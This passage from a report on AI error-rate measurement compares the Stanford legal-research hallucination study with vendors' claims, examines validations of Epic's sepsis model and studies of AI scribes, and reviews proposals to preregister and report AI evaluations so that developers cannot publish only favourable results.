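The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI searches only Thomson Reuters' own guides, checklists and templates. Thomson Reuters objected that the tool was not meant for researching cases and statutes.

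Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker made the same complaint and supported it with a test. The researchers had shown Ask Practical Law AI accepting a question's false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. Lambert asked the Westlaw tool the same question, and it correctly replied that she had not dissented.

The criticism was fair, but Thomson Reuters had caused the problem by refusing the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawSites that this illustrated the lack of transparency the study was about. The company then granted access, and the researchers ran the same questions on the tool between 23 and 27 May. The Westlaw tool gave twice as many accurate answers as the product they had tested first, and nearly twice as many hallucinated ones.

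LexisNexis objected that the researchers had never contacted it and that it had upgraded Lexis+ AI in late April, after the tests. Pfeifer said the company's own analysis suggested a much lower hallucination rate, but gave no figure. LexisNexis still used the study in its marketing. *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), dated 1 June, advertised an accuracy rate more than three times that of a rival product, Ask Practical Law AI. The revised study, with the more relevant comparison, had come out two days earlier.

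### Why the figures differ

Thomson Reuters responded to the revised study by reporting its own accuracy rate of approximately 90%. Dahn wrote that the company had tested the tool on "hundreds of real-world legal research questions". Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company did not publish the questions or the grading rules. Dahn suggested that the researchers had found more errors because they had included types of questions that customers "very rarely or never" ask.

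We can check part of this explanation against the study's counts. The false-premise and simple factual questions look the least like ordinary legal research. Excluding them raises the hallucination rate to 19% for Lexis+ AI (29 of 150) and 37% for the Westlaw tool (56 of 150).

No other mix of the study's question types would bring the Westlaw tool close to 90% accuracy either. Magesh and colleagues divided their questions into 15 types, and apart from two questions about a fictional judge, the tool was accurate on at most 70% of the questions of any type. On bar exam questions and well-known legal rules, it was accurate on 22 of 40. Customers may ask easier questions within each type, but only the vendors can see what customers ask.

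The researchers acknowledge that they chose difficult questions and that their figures do not estimate the error rate in ordinary use. Hard questions are reasonable for their purpose, which was to find out whether RAG had solved the problem of hallucinations, as the marketing suggested.

Differences in grading could explain more of the gap. Dahn distinguishes entirely wrong answers from correct answers that contain a wrong reference or a stray false statement, and he says the entirely wrong ones are quite rare in the company's tests. The researchers count all three as hallucinations. But to reach 90% accuracy on the study's questions, Thomson Reuters would have had to count all 51 of the Westlaw tool's incomplete responses and about 46 of its 66 hallucinated ones as accurate. That is hard to believe, because four of the ten Westlaw examples in the article state the opposite of what a court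 decided.

LexisNexis's claim differs from the measured result mostly because the two define hallucination differently. All its links may have led to real documents even though 17% of its answers were hallucinated. Even the promise about links is in some doubt, because Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI cited cases supposedly decided in 2025. A difference in definition can also explain Thomson Reuters's "nearly zero", but the 90% figure requires much easier questions, much more lenient grading or both. The tools also performed worse than a buyer would expect after reading that they avoid hallucinations. The researchers did not evaluate CoCounsel, so their results do not test Casetext's claim.

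### What preregistration settled

The researchers preregistered their questions, which addressed the suspicion that they had tried many and kept those the tools got wrong. This mattered most for the Westlaw tool, because they had fixed the questions two months before they could use it.

The researchers edited 15 questions after registering them, mostly to make clear that a question concerned a federal court. They listed every edit and recalculated the results without those questions. The hallucination rates fell slightly, to 16% for Lexis+ AI, 15% for Ask Practical Law AI and 31% for the Westlaw tool. They also disclosed that they had tried one of the registered questions on a tool beforehand.

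But registering questions doesn't make them representative or settle whether a miscited case should count as a hallucination. Readers can partly check the labeling themselves, because the researchers published questions, responses and labels. They withheld a random half of the dataset so that future tests could use questions that models hadn't seen in training.

### Newer products and newer tests

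The 2024 rates don't describe the products lawyers can buy now. LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel for Westlaw in August 2025. Newer models may have reduced the errors, but this isn't certain. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently.

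Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the largest later test of legal research tools on everyday questions, included neither market leader. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had produced them. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The specialist tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. All four products had higher overall scores than a group of lawyers working without AI.

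These scores measure accuracy rather than hallucination rates, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. A bigger weakness is that any vendor could withdraw its product before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. As with the unpublished antidepressant trials, readers can't know how much better the omissions make the published results look.

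In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) did test newer tools from both market leaders, though on a narrower task. The companies market these tools for comparing the laws of all 50 states. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, using a compilation by US Department of Labor lawyers as the answer key. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%.

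The two tools made very different mistakes. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the key but also reported 596 that were not in it. Lexis+ AI reported only 97 that were not in the key but missed 71% of those that were. A lawyer using Westlaw's tool would waste time on laws that don't apply, while a lawyer relying on Lexis+ AI would overlook most of the relevant ones.

Afane and colleagues found that the answer key was faulty because the government's lawyers had missed many provisions. They were also testing a tool that some of them had helped to develop, and they corrected the key only where that tool appeared to be wrong. This raised the tool's accuracy from 83% to 92%, a gain of roughly 150 answers. Even if all those corrections had also favoured Westlaw's tool, its accuracy would have risen only to about 67%. The researchers also had to cut the background they gave with each question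 because Westlaw limits queries to 300 characters, although customers face the same limit.

Neither company appears to have answered such tests with a published rate that outsiders can check. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes a legal blog's complaint that the vendors disputed the Stanford study's methods and cited unpublished internal data. Both companies advise customers to check the tools' output. Dahn wrote in 2024 that lawyers would need to check every answer even at an error rate of 1%, and LexisNexis (2025) tells users to vet every linked citation before relying on it.

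*Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker covers every kind of AI tool, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the total can't be used to calculate an error rate.

A few cases involve the specialist products. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, criticised a lawyer in *U.S. v. Farris* for briefs prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer's failure to check them.

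## Hospital AI measured in use: sepsis alerts and clinical notes

Only the vendors could see how often the legal research tools failed on customers' questions. Hospitals can more easily measure a tool in ordinary use, because they record what it predicted and what then happened to the patient. The best-documented case is a model from Epic Systems that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The model produces a risk score rather than text, so it can't hallucinate. But a large hospital could not reproduce Epic's accuracy figures, for reasons that apply to error rates of every kind.

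### The Michigan test

More than half of US hospitals use Epic's electronic records. Epic's original sepsis model, released in 2018, recalculates each patient's score several times an hour on a scale from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers an alert.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 study by Karandeep Singh and colleagues, who tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They counted a patient as septic if the record met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it combined a diagnosis code for sepsis with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the results were:

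| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

An alert was triggered for 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. The alerts were right in 843 of 6,971 cases, a positive predictive value of 12%. Doctors would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

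Both numbers depend on the threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen septic patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Singh's team measured 0.63, whereas Epic's documents and its earlier reports with other health systems gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

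The AUC is easy to misread as the share of patients classified correctly. The model classified about 80% of the Michigan hospitalisations correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had tested the model without the tuning it needs, and that their low threshold would suit only a team that wanted to check many patients. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range of five to eight. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of septic patients and would have missed more. Changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUC, though retraining the model on Michigan's own data might have changed it.

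*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic also pointed to 183 patients whom the model would probably have identified and doctors might have missed. These were septic patients in the study who triggered an alert but hadn't received antibiotics in time. The researchers saw the same 183 as a sign of failure, writing that the tool "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". But 183 is 7% of all the septic patients, including those whom doctors treated promptly. If it were 7% of those whom doctors missed, as the quotation literally says, doctors would have missed practically every septic patient. A hospital might learn more from knowing that one in 38 patients who triggered an alert was septic and hadn't received antibiotics in time.

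Epic denied that the model was secret, because customers can see its formula and accuracy measurements, though outsiders can't. ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* quotes the complaint that without independent evaluation it is "hard to know how much to trust a model's confidential information sheet".

### Why the figures differed

Singh and Epic had defined sepsis differently, and Singh didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill in different ways, and clinicians overlook some cases.

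In a later test, the measured performance of Epic's revised model varied with the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the model on the same 198,494 visits to Massachusetts hospitals using three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research, and 0.85 under the CDC's. The number of patients counted as septic ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

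Epic and Michigan had also tested the model on different patients. The model performs worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Results also depend on which visits a test includes. In the Massachusetts data, 68% of visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Very few of them had sepsis, and a model can easily give most such patients low scores. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, among whom it is harder to tell who has sepsis.

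The third cause is timing. Antibiotics were among the original model's inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time choosing an earlier cutoff in the patient's stay and ignoring scores after it.

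| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians first ordered sepsis tests or treatment, if that came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 2021 study counted predictions only until patients met the sepsis criteria, and its result of 0.63 is close to the 0.62 here. But clinicians had already placed an order by then in 85% of the septic hospitalisations, and before those orders the model did no better than chance. About 4.9% of all patients developed sepsis, so an alert with a positive predictive value of 5% gave doctors almost no information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) says the useful data could enter the record too late to help clinicians get ahead on treatment.

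Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because the record contains less information for any model to use early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that more than half of the Epic model's fall came from having to predict earlier, and the rest from losing the clues that doctors' actions had provided.

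At Michigan, changing which scores were counted could lower the AUC from 0.87 to 0.62, more than the gap between Epic's figures and Singh's. That doesn't prove timing caused the original gap. To measure how much each of the three causes contributed, someone would have to rerun Epic's own tests with Michigan's definition and cut-off.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one formula, and it is trained to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria. Each health system can train it on local records. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using it.

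*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated sepsis model on 227,091 visits at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic's staff told the researchers in a video call that the model had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 across three sites.

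| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the results supported the developer's figure. Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study, which makes the good result more convincing. The researchers also ran the original model in the background, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at one of the four health systems even the old model performed as well as Epic had said.

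The revised model seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions, though the evidence is mixed. In the Massachusetts test under the Sepsis-3 definition, ignoring scores after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics didn't change the AUC. Ignoring scores after the first lactate order, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

The exclusions in the table make the model look better than a hospital would find it. Epic advises customers to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. A hospital can't exclude these patients, and if they count as missed cases, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

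False alarms also remain common, and the rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per patient or per high score. At Michigan, 13% of the patients whose scores crossed the threshold developed sepsis at some point in their stay. But the model scores each patient dozens of times, and clinicians would have had to check 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, which reduces the work but doesn't make any single alert more accurate.

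When researchers apply the Sepsis-3 definition to medical records, they count a patient as septic only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed therefore counts as not having it. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order both, which can make a false alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new model's introduction, so this effect was probably small. Dutta and colleagues avoided it by hiding the scores from clinicians during their test.

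None of these measures shows whether patients benefit. When Kamran's study came out, Epic said other organisations had published evidence of better outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. MetroHealth reported that emergency patients whose doctors had access to the warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than those with usual care. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found patients didn't receive antibiotics any sooner. A low AUC doesn't rule out a benefit, because an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion might still get a busy team to act on it.

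### Notes written by AI

Hospitals are now buying AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from the audio of a consultation but can hallucinate. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a clinic using Epic's scribe in Dutch reports that the drug pantoprazole became *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", and that nebivolol became a statement that the patient was having no fun. A doctor will spot those errors immediately. More worryingly, after a patient described a history of cancer, the draft note included advice to the patient to continue chemotherapy.

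Published hallucination rates of around 1% to 3% for AI scribes are hard to compare. *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 commentary, notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions. This choice can affect the reported rate more than the quality of the tool does. In Stanford's test of AI-drafted hospital summaries, for example, omissions were about 12 times as common as hallucinations.

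*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes one of the more careful study designs. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes and rated 356 of them. They checked for hallucinations, omissions, bias and material that didn't belong in the note, and graded each error by the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. The ratings therefore apply to the AI's drafts, before the physicians edited them. Even if the physicians had found no severe hallucinations in 356 randomly chosen notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, by the rule of three.

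The vendor's figure in this pilot was the percentage of text that physicians edited. Like the edit rate for Pieces Technologies' summaries, this is weak evidence of accuracy, and doctors also change wording they merely dislike. The figure can't be compared with the physicians' ratings, as Epic's was with Michigan's, because the two measure different things. Pieces, by contrast, advertised an error rate, though outsiders couldn't check it.

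In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians in one medical group audited a random selection of their own notes. They found hallucinations and omissions infrequent, and considered the scribe safe as long as someone reviewed each note before submitting it. A clinician who was in the room knows things that no outside reviewer does, but someone who has just accepted a draft is badly placed to notice what it left out. The study attributes the difficulty of independent validation partly to vendors' secrecy about their models, but a second clinician could compare a note with a recording without knowing anything about the model.

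A 2025 comparison of six AI scribes for primary care, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, found omissions with all six. It recorded only whether each type of error occurred at least once, so a scribe that left out one detail would get the same mark as one that left out fifty.

Hospitals also need to know how often doctors make such errors without AI. Existing records are far from complete, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omissions as especially common in intensive care. *For the record*, a 2026 review, reports that reviewers often prefer AI-written notes and rate them well for organisation and thoroughness. It also warns that fluent drafts can contain omissions and hallucinations serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

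A hospital should measure errors in notes before and after clinicians edit them. Suppose 5% of an AI scribe's drafts contain a hallucination and clinicians correct four out of five of those drafts. Then 1% of the notes in patients' records contain a hallucination. If clinicians come to trust the scribe and correct only two out of five, the share in patients' records triples to 3%, although the software hasn't changed.

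### What a sound field measurement requires

Reviewers need a random sample of all the cases the tool is meant to handle. If Singh's team had looked only at patients with alerts, they would have found the false alarms but none of the 1,709 missed cases. The sample must also include cases in which the tool produced nothing usable, such as the patients who became septic in their first hour. If clinicians choose which notes to rate, and are twice as likely to rate a note that contains an error, a true error rate of 3% will appear to be 5.8%.

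Random samples have to be large when the condition is rare. A sample of 1,000 Michigan hospitalisations would contain about 66 septic patients. If the model caught 22 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity would run from 23% to 45%.

The reviewers should also judge each case themselves before they see the tool's output. For a clinical note, a second clinician could listen to the recording, list what the note should contain, and only then read the draft. For sepsis, clinicians could review patients' records with the scores hidden, instead of relying on a definition that depends on treatment. Using clinicians' judgement could change the results considerably. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients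 met the Sepsis-3 definition. The revised Epic model's typical warning at Emory came only 1.9 hours before patients met that definition, which would often be too late by these clinicians' standards.

A hospital needs separate results for each site and each kind of patient. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of the septic patients in the test, and would have missed many more at Emory's threshold of 37. In Massachusetts, the type of hospital made little difference under Sepsis-3, with an AUC of 0.88 at academic centres and 0.90 at community hospitals, but the type of visit mattered much more. Results also need to be labelled with the tool's version, because more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original model in August 2025 and the better figures don't apply to them.

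## Proposals to register AI evaluations in advance

A hospital or developer can run a well-designed test repeatedly and publish only the result it likes. To prevent this, several groups of researchers want people who test AI to register their plans in advance, as medical researchers do.

### The best of five tests

Suppose a model makes errors on 4% of questions of a certain kind. Its developer draws five separate sets of 500 such questions, tests the model on each and publishes the lowest error rate. The model makes an average of 20 errors per set, with a standard deviation of

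√(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4 errors.

The lowest of five results averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, or about 15 errors here. The published rate is then about 3.0% on average, even though no number is false. If the developer tests an equally good rival once, the rival's rate will average 4%, and the developer can advertise a quarter fewer errors than the rival.

Readers cannot tell from the confidence interval whether a developer published its only test result or the best of five. For 15 errors in 500 questions, the 95% Wilson interval is 1.8% to 4.9% in both cases. But the interval falls entirely below the true rate about 2% of the time when the developer runs one test, and about 9% of the time when it publishes the best of five. Publishing all five results would typically give about 100 errors in 2,500 questions and an interval of 3.3% to 4.8%, which is narrower and is not biased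 by picking the best result.

These five tests differ only by luck. A developer can also change the prompt, the settings or the grader between runs, which can move the result much further. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested language models for anchoring, in which estimates drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and present them as proof of a robust finding.

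Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable because their fixed questions and standard measure leave fewer choices to make. That protection is weak for many hallucination rates, because developers such as OpenAI choose their own prompts, grader and definition of an error.

### PREP-Eval, stage by stage

The most detailed proposal comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations. It has six phases:

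1. **Goals.** The evaluators write down why they are running the test, what they want to measure and how much uncertainty they can accept.
2. **Design.** They choose the test methods, justify the choice and specify how they will analyse the results.
3. **Plan.** They add a timetable and a list of resources, then submit everything so far to a repository that records the date.
4. **Data collection.** They try the test on a small scale, fix any problems, document the changes and run it in full.
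5. **Analysis.** They carry out the planned analysis, check its assumptions and look into anything unexpected.
6. **Conclusions.** They file a final report alongside the original plan and explain every deviation from it.

The repository could be the Open Science Framework (OSF), which many psychologists use. It lets researchers keep a plan hidden until they choose to release it. Evaluators may change their minds at any stage and go back to an earlier one, and the dated plan lets readers see what changed.

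PREP-Eval lets evaluators register their plans publicly or privately. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages people from registering a test they have already run, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan. A private plan gets no such scrutiny from the public. A developer could also file five private plans, one for each set of questions in the example above, and release only the plan that goes with the best result.

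The protocol comes with six worked examples. Five apply it to existing studies, including one that searched for prompts that made the older model GPT-3 state falsehoods, and the sixth is hypothetical. The examples show that people can fill in the forms for very different kinds of test, but they can't show that the protocol reduces selective reporting, since nobody used it to register the five studies before they ran.

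### What an entry would contain

Vaccaro offers a template for registering AI experiments, with fields for the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the grader and the treatment of refusals. An invented entry for a medical chatbot's hallucination rate, built on similar fields, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The dated version on sale on 1 May, at the default reasoning effort |
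| Question source | A random 2,000 of the medical questions that users sent in April. The first national lottery draw after registration supplies the random seed |
| Error | A response with at least one false or unsupported medical claim |
| Denominator | All 2,000 questions, with the number of abstentions reported separately |
| Grader | A named version of another company's model, with its instructions attached. Two doctors also label 1,000 of the responses without seeing its verdicts |
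| Tools | Web search on, no memory of earlier conversations, system prompt attached |
| Number of runs | One response per question. The tester resends a failed request once, then counts it as an abstention |
| Earlier tests | 12 prompts tried on 300 other questions, with all results attached |
| Analysis | Error rate corrected for the grader's mistakes, with a 95% interval |
| Rule for publishing | The developer publishes the result by 30 June, whatever it is and even if it withdraws the model |

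The random seed is the number that determines which questions a program picks. The lottery picks the seed because a developer who chose it could draw five samples, test the model on all of them and register the seed of the sample on which the model scored best.

The entry on earlier tests serves a similar purpose. Vaccaro points out that trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is often legitimate, but readers need to know, because the chosen prompt may be the one that produced the desired result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the EU, tells evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded. It also tells them to adjust prompts on one set of questions and reserve another, typically 20% to 30% of the total, for the final result. The guide's glossary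 calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations, but the guide has no section on how to do it.

Even a complete entry wouldn't make a test on public exam questions a good guide to ordinary use.

### Registering for a model that isn't out yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a method that relies less on researchers' honesty than a record of earlier tests does. It is meant for researchers who use language models to label data, as an AI grader does in a hallucination test. These researchers can reword the instructions until the labels support the conclusion they want, then register the final wording as if it were the first. The method requires them to register the full procedure and a rule for choosing a future model, then run the procedure on the first eligible model released.

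Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models classified 100 peer reviews of scientific papers as human-written or AI-written. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were AI-written. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair from one person on consecutive days, and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs.

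The researchers used 11 configurations, which differed in prompt wording, sampling settings and whether the model received items one at a time or in batches. They counted a result as hacked if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Then they checked whether a configuration that produced a hacked result on one model also did so on the next model released. They began with 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, registered the procedure on 25 March 2026 and added six models that came out later.

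| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked results | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, not hacked on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |
| Not hacked, among all usable results | 174 of 197 (88%) | 140 of 184 (76%) |

The registered part of the study used xAI's Grok 4.20, which came out six days after registration. Six of the seven configurations that had produced hacked results on the previous model failed to do so on Grok 4.20. That fits the earlier results, but with only seven cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the share that failed runs from 49% to 97%.

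The last row of the table, counted from the study's full results, makes the success look less impressive. On the food diaries, 76% of all results were not hacked, so a configuration that had just produced a hacked result was almost as likely as any other to fail on the next model. Many of these hacks were probably due to chance. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues put the threshold for statistical significance at 59%, which only two of the 184 results reached. They chose the lower threshold of 53% to detect small shifts.

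Hacked results on the peer reviews recurred on the next model 26% of the time, compared with 12% among all results. For instance, sending the reviews in batches of ten produced hacked results on the successive models Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Waiting for a new model therefore protects well against lucky results, but less well against a prompt that exploits a weakness several models share.

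The method doesn't seem to hide real effects. When the researchers changed the mix of food diaries so that the second day really was lower in calories more often, testing the next model detected the difference about as often as retesting the same model. The wait for the next eligible model is also short. For someone registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait would have been 10.3 days.

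Outsiders could easily adapt this to hallucination rates by registering a test for the next model from OpenAI or Google. It would work less well for developers, who can use a model for months before its release. They would have to register their tests before the model was trained, and outsiders can't see when training ends. The preregistered study of legal research tools had a similar safeguard by accident, because the researchers fixed their questions before they could use the Westlaw tool.

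### What the reporting standards require

Readers can compare a plan with the published result only if the developer describes the test in enough detail. Three recent documents set out what that description should include.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help somebody misuse chemical or biological agents. It doesn't apply to hallucination rates, but most of its requirements would suit them. Under STREAM, developers must report the exact model version, the number of test items, the grader and how it compares with human graders, the number of runs, and the uncertainty in the result.

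STREAM also requires developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. They get full credit only if they registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Otherwise, a developer could register every detail of the test and still decide afterwards what counts as a good result. For example, a developer measuring hallucination rates might register that it will claim an improvement only if the new model's rate is at least one percentage point below the old one's.

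*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that gathers published results and shows which details are missing. The researchers built it because developers have rarely filled in new forms. One of its sources is *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format and public repository for evaluation results. The cards show who reported a result, whether anyone else has reported it and whether a reader has the settings needed to repeat the test, but they give no grades.

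Most readers don't have those settings. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few basic settings on the researchers' list. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some developers may have published the details in places the software didn't read, but readers would still have to hunt for them.

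The cards also have a field for a link to a preregistration, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The empty fields may not mean that the benchmarks lacked preregistrations, because the software fills the cards largely from databases that may have no place for such a link.

The third document is the draft guidance AI 800-2, which NIST released on 30 January 2026. It covers how to define a test's purpose and choose benchmarks, how to run the test, and how to analyse and report the results. Its practices are all voluntary, and its intended users include developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators.

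None of this has made developers more open overall. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). Academics aren't much more open. The paper's own preregistered audit of published AI evaluations found that only 18.4% of the full papers gave the test date, and 21.2% of papers on models with an optional reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on.

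Better reporting can't replace registration. Carro and colleagues warn that a form filled in after an evaluation can make questionable practices look respectable. The developer in the first example could truthfully complete every field for its best set of questions without mentioning the other four sets.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

An AI developer can run five tests in an afternoon without telling anyone and then register the best one, whereas a drug trial requires hospitals, patients and ethics committees, so many outsiders know that it took place. Vaccaro quotes economists who argued that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistration.

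Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because expense no longer discourages people from trying one version after another. Researchers who pool existing studies can also repeat their analyses very cheaply, yet registering such reviews in advance is now widely accepted. This is a good reply for academics, who would risk their reputations by signing a false statement that they hadn't started their experiments. It is less convincing for a company whose tests outsiders can't see, and Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie.

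A public list of every run would deal with the problem more directly. Readers could see that the 3.0% was the best of five and calculate the overall rate. *Every Eval Ever* already provides a format for such a list, but contributors submit results after they have them, so readers can't tell when a run is missing. Somebody would need access to the developer's logs to confirm that its list was complete.

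Another difference is that a drug stays the same throughout a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many existing guidelines assume an unchanging treatment, whereas developers may update a model in the middle of a study. A slow registration process would also make published tests lag further behind the best models. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the typical paper already used models well below the best available at the time of the test, by more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

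Developers could avoid this by registering a test once and applying it to every new release. They could still improve the test, but only by filing a dated change. OpenAI's switch from testing on ordinary requests to testing on conversations that users had flagged would then have been easy to spot, and a sensible rule would have required results on both sets for at least one release. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by preregistering forecasts of how its models would behave in real ChatGPT traffic.

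Reusing a test creates a different risk, because a model can learn published questions during training. Publishing a trial protocol doesn't carry this risk, because reading it doesn't improve a patient's health. The usual solution is for the developer to seal the plan by publishing a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file that contains the plan and questions. Nobody can work out the questions from the string, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the string and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

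As with private registration, a developer can seal five plans and open only one. A registry could prevent this by showing how many sealed plans each developer has filed and opening them all on a fixed date. Sealing protects the questions only until the first test, when an outside tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers.

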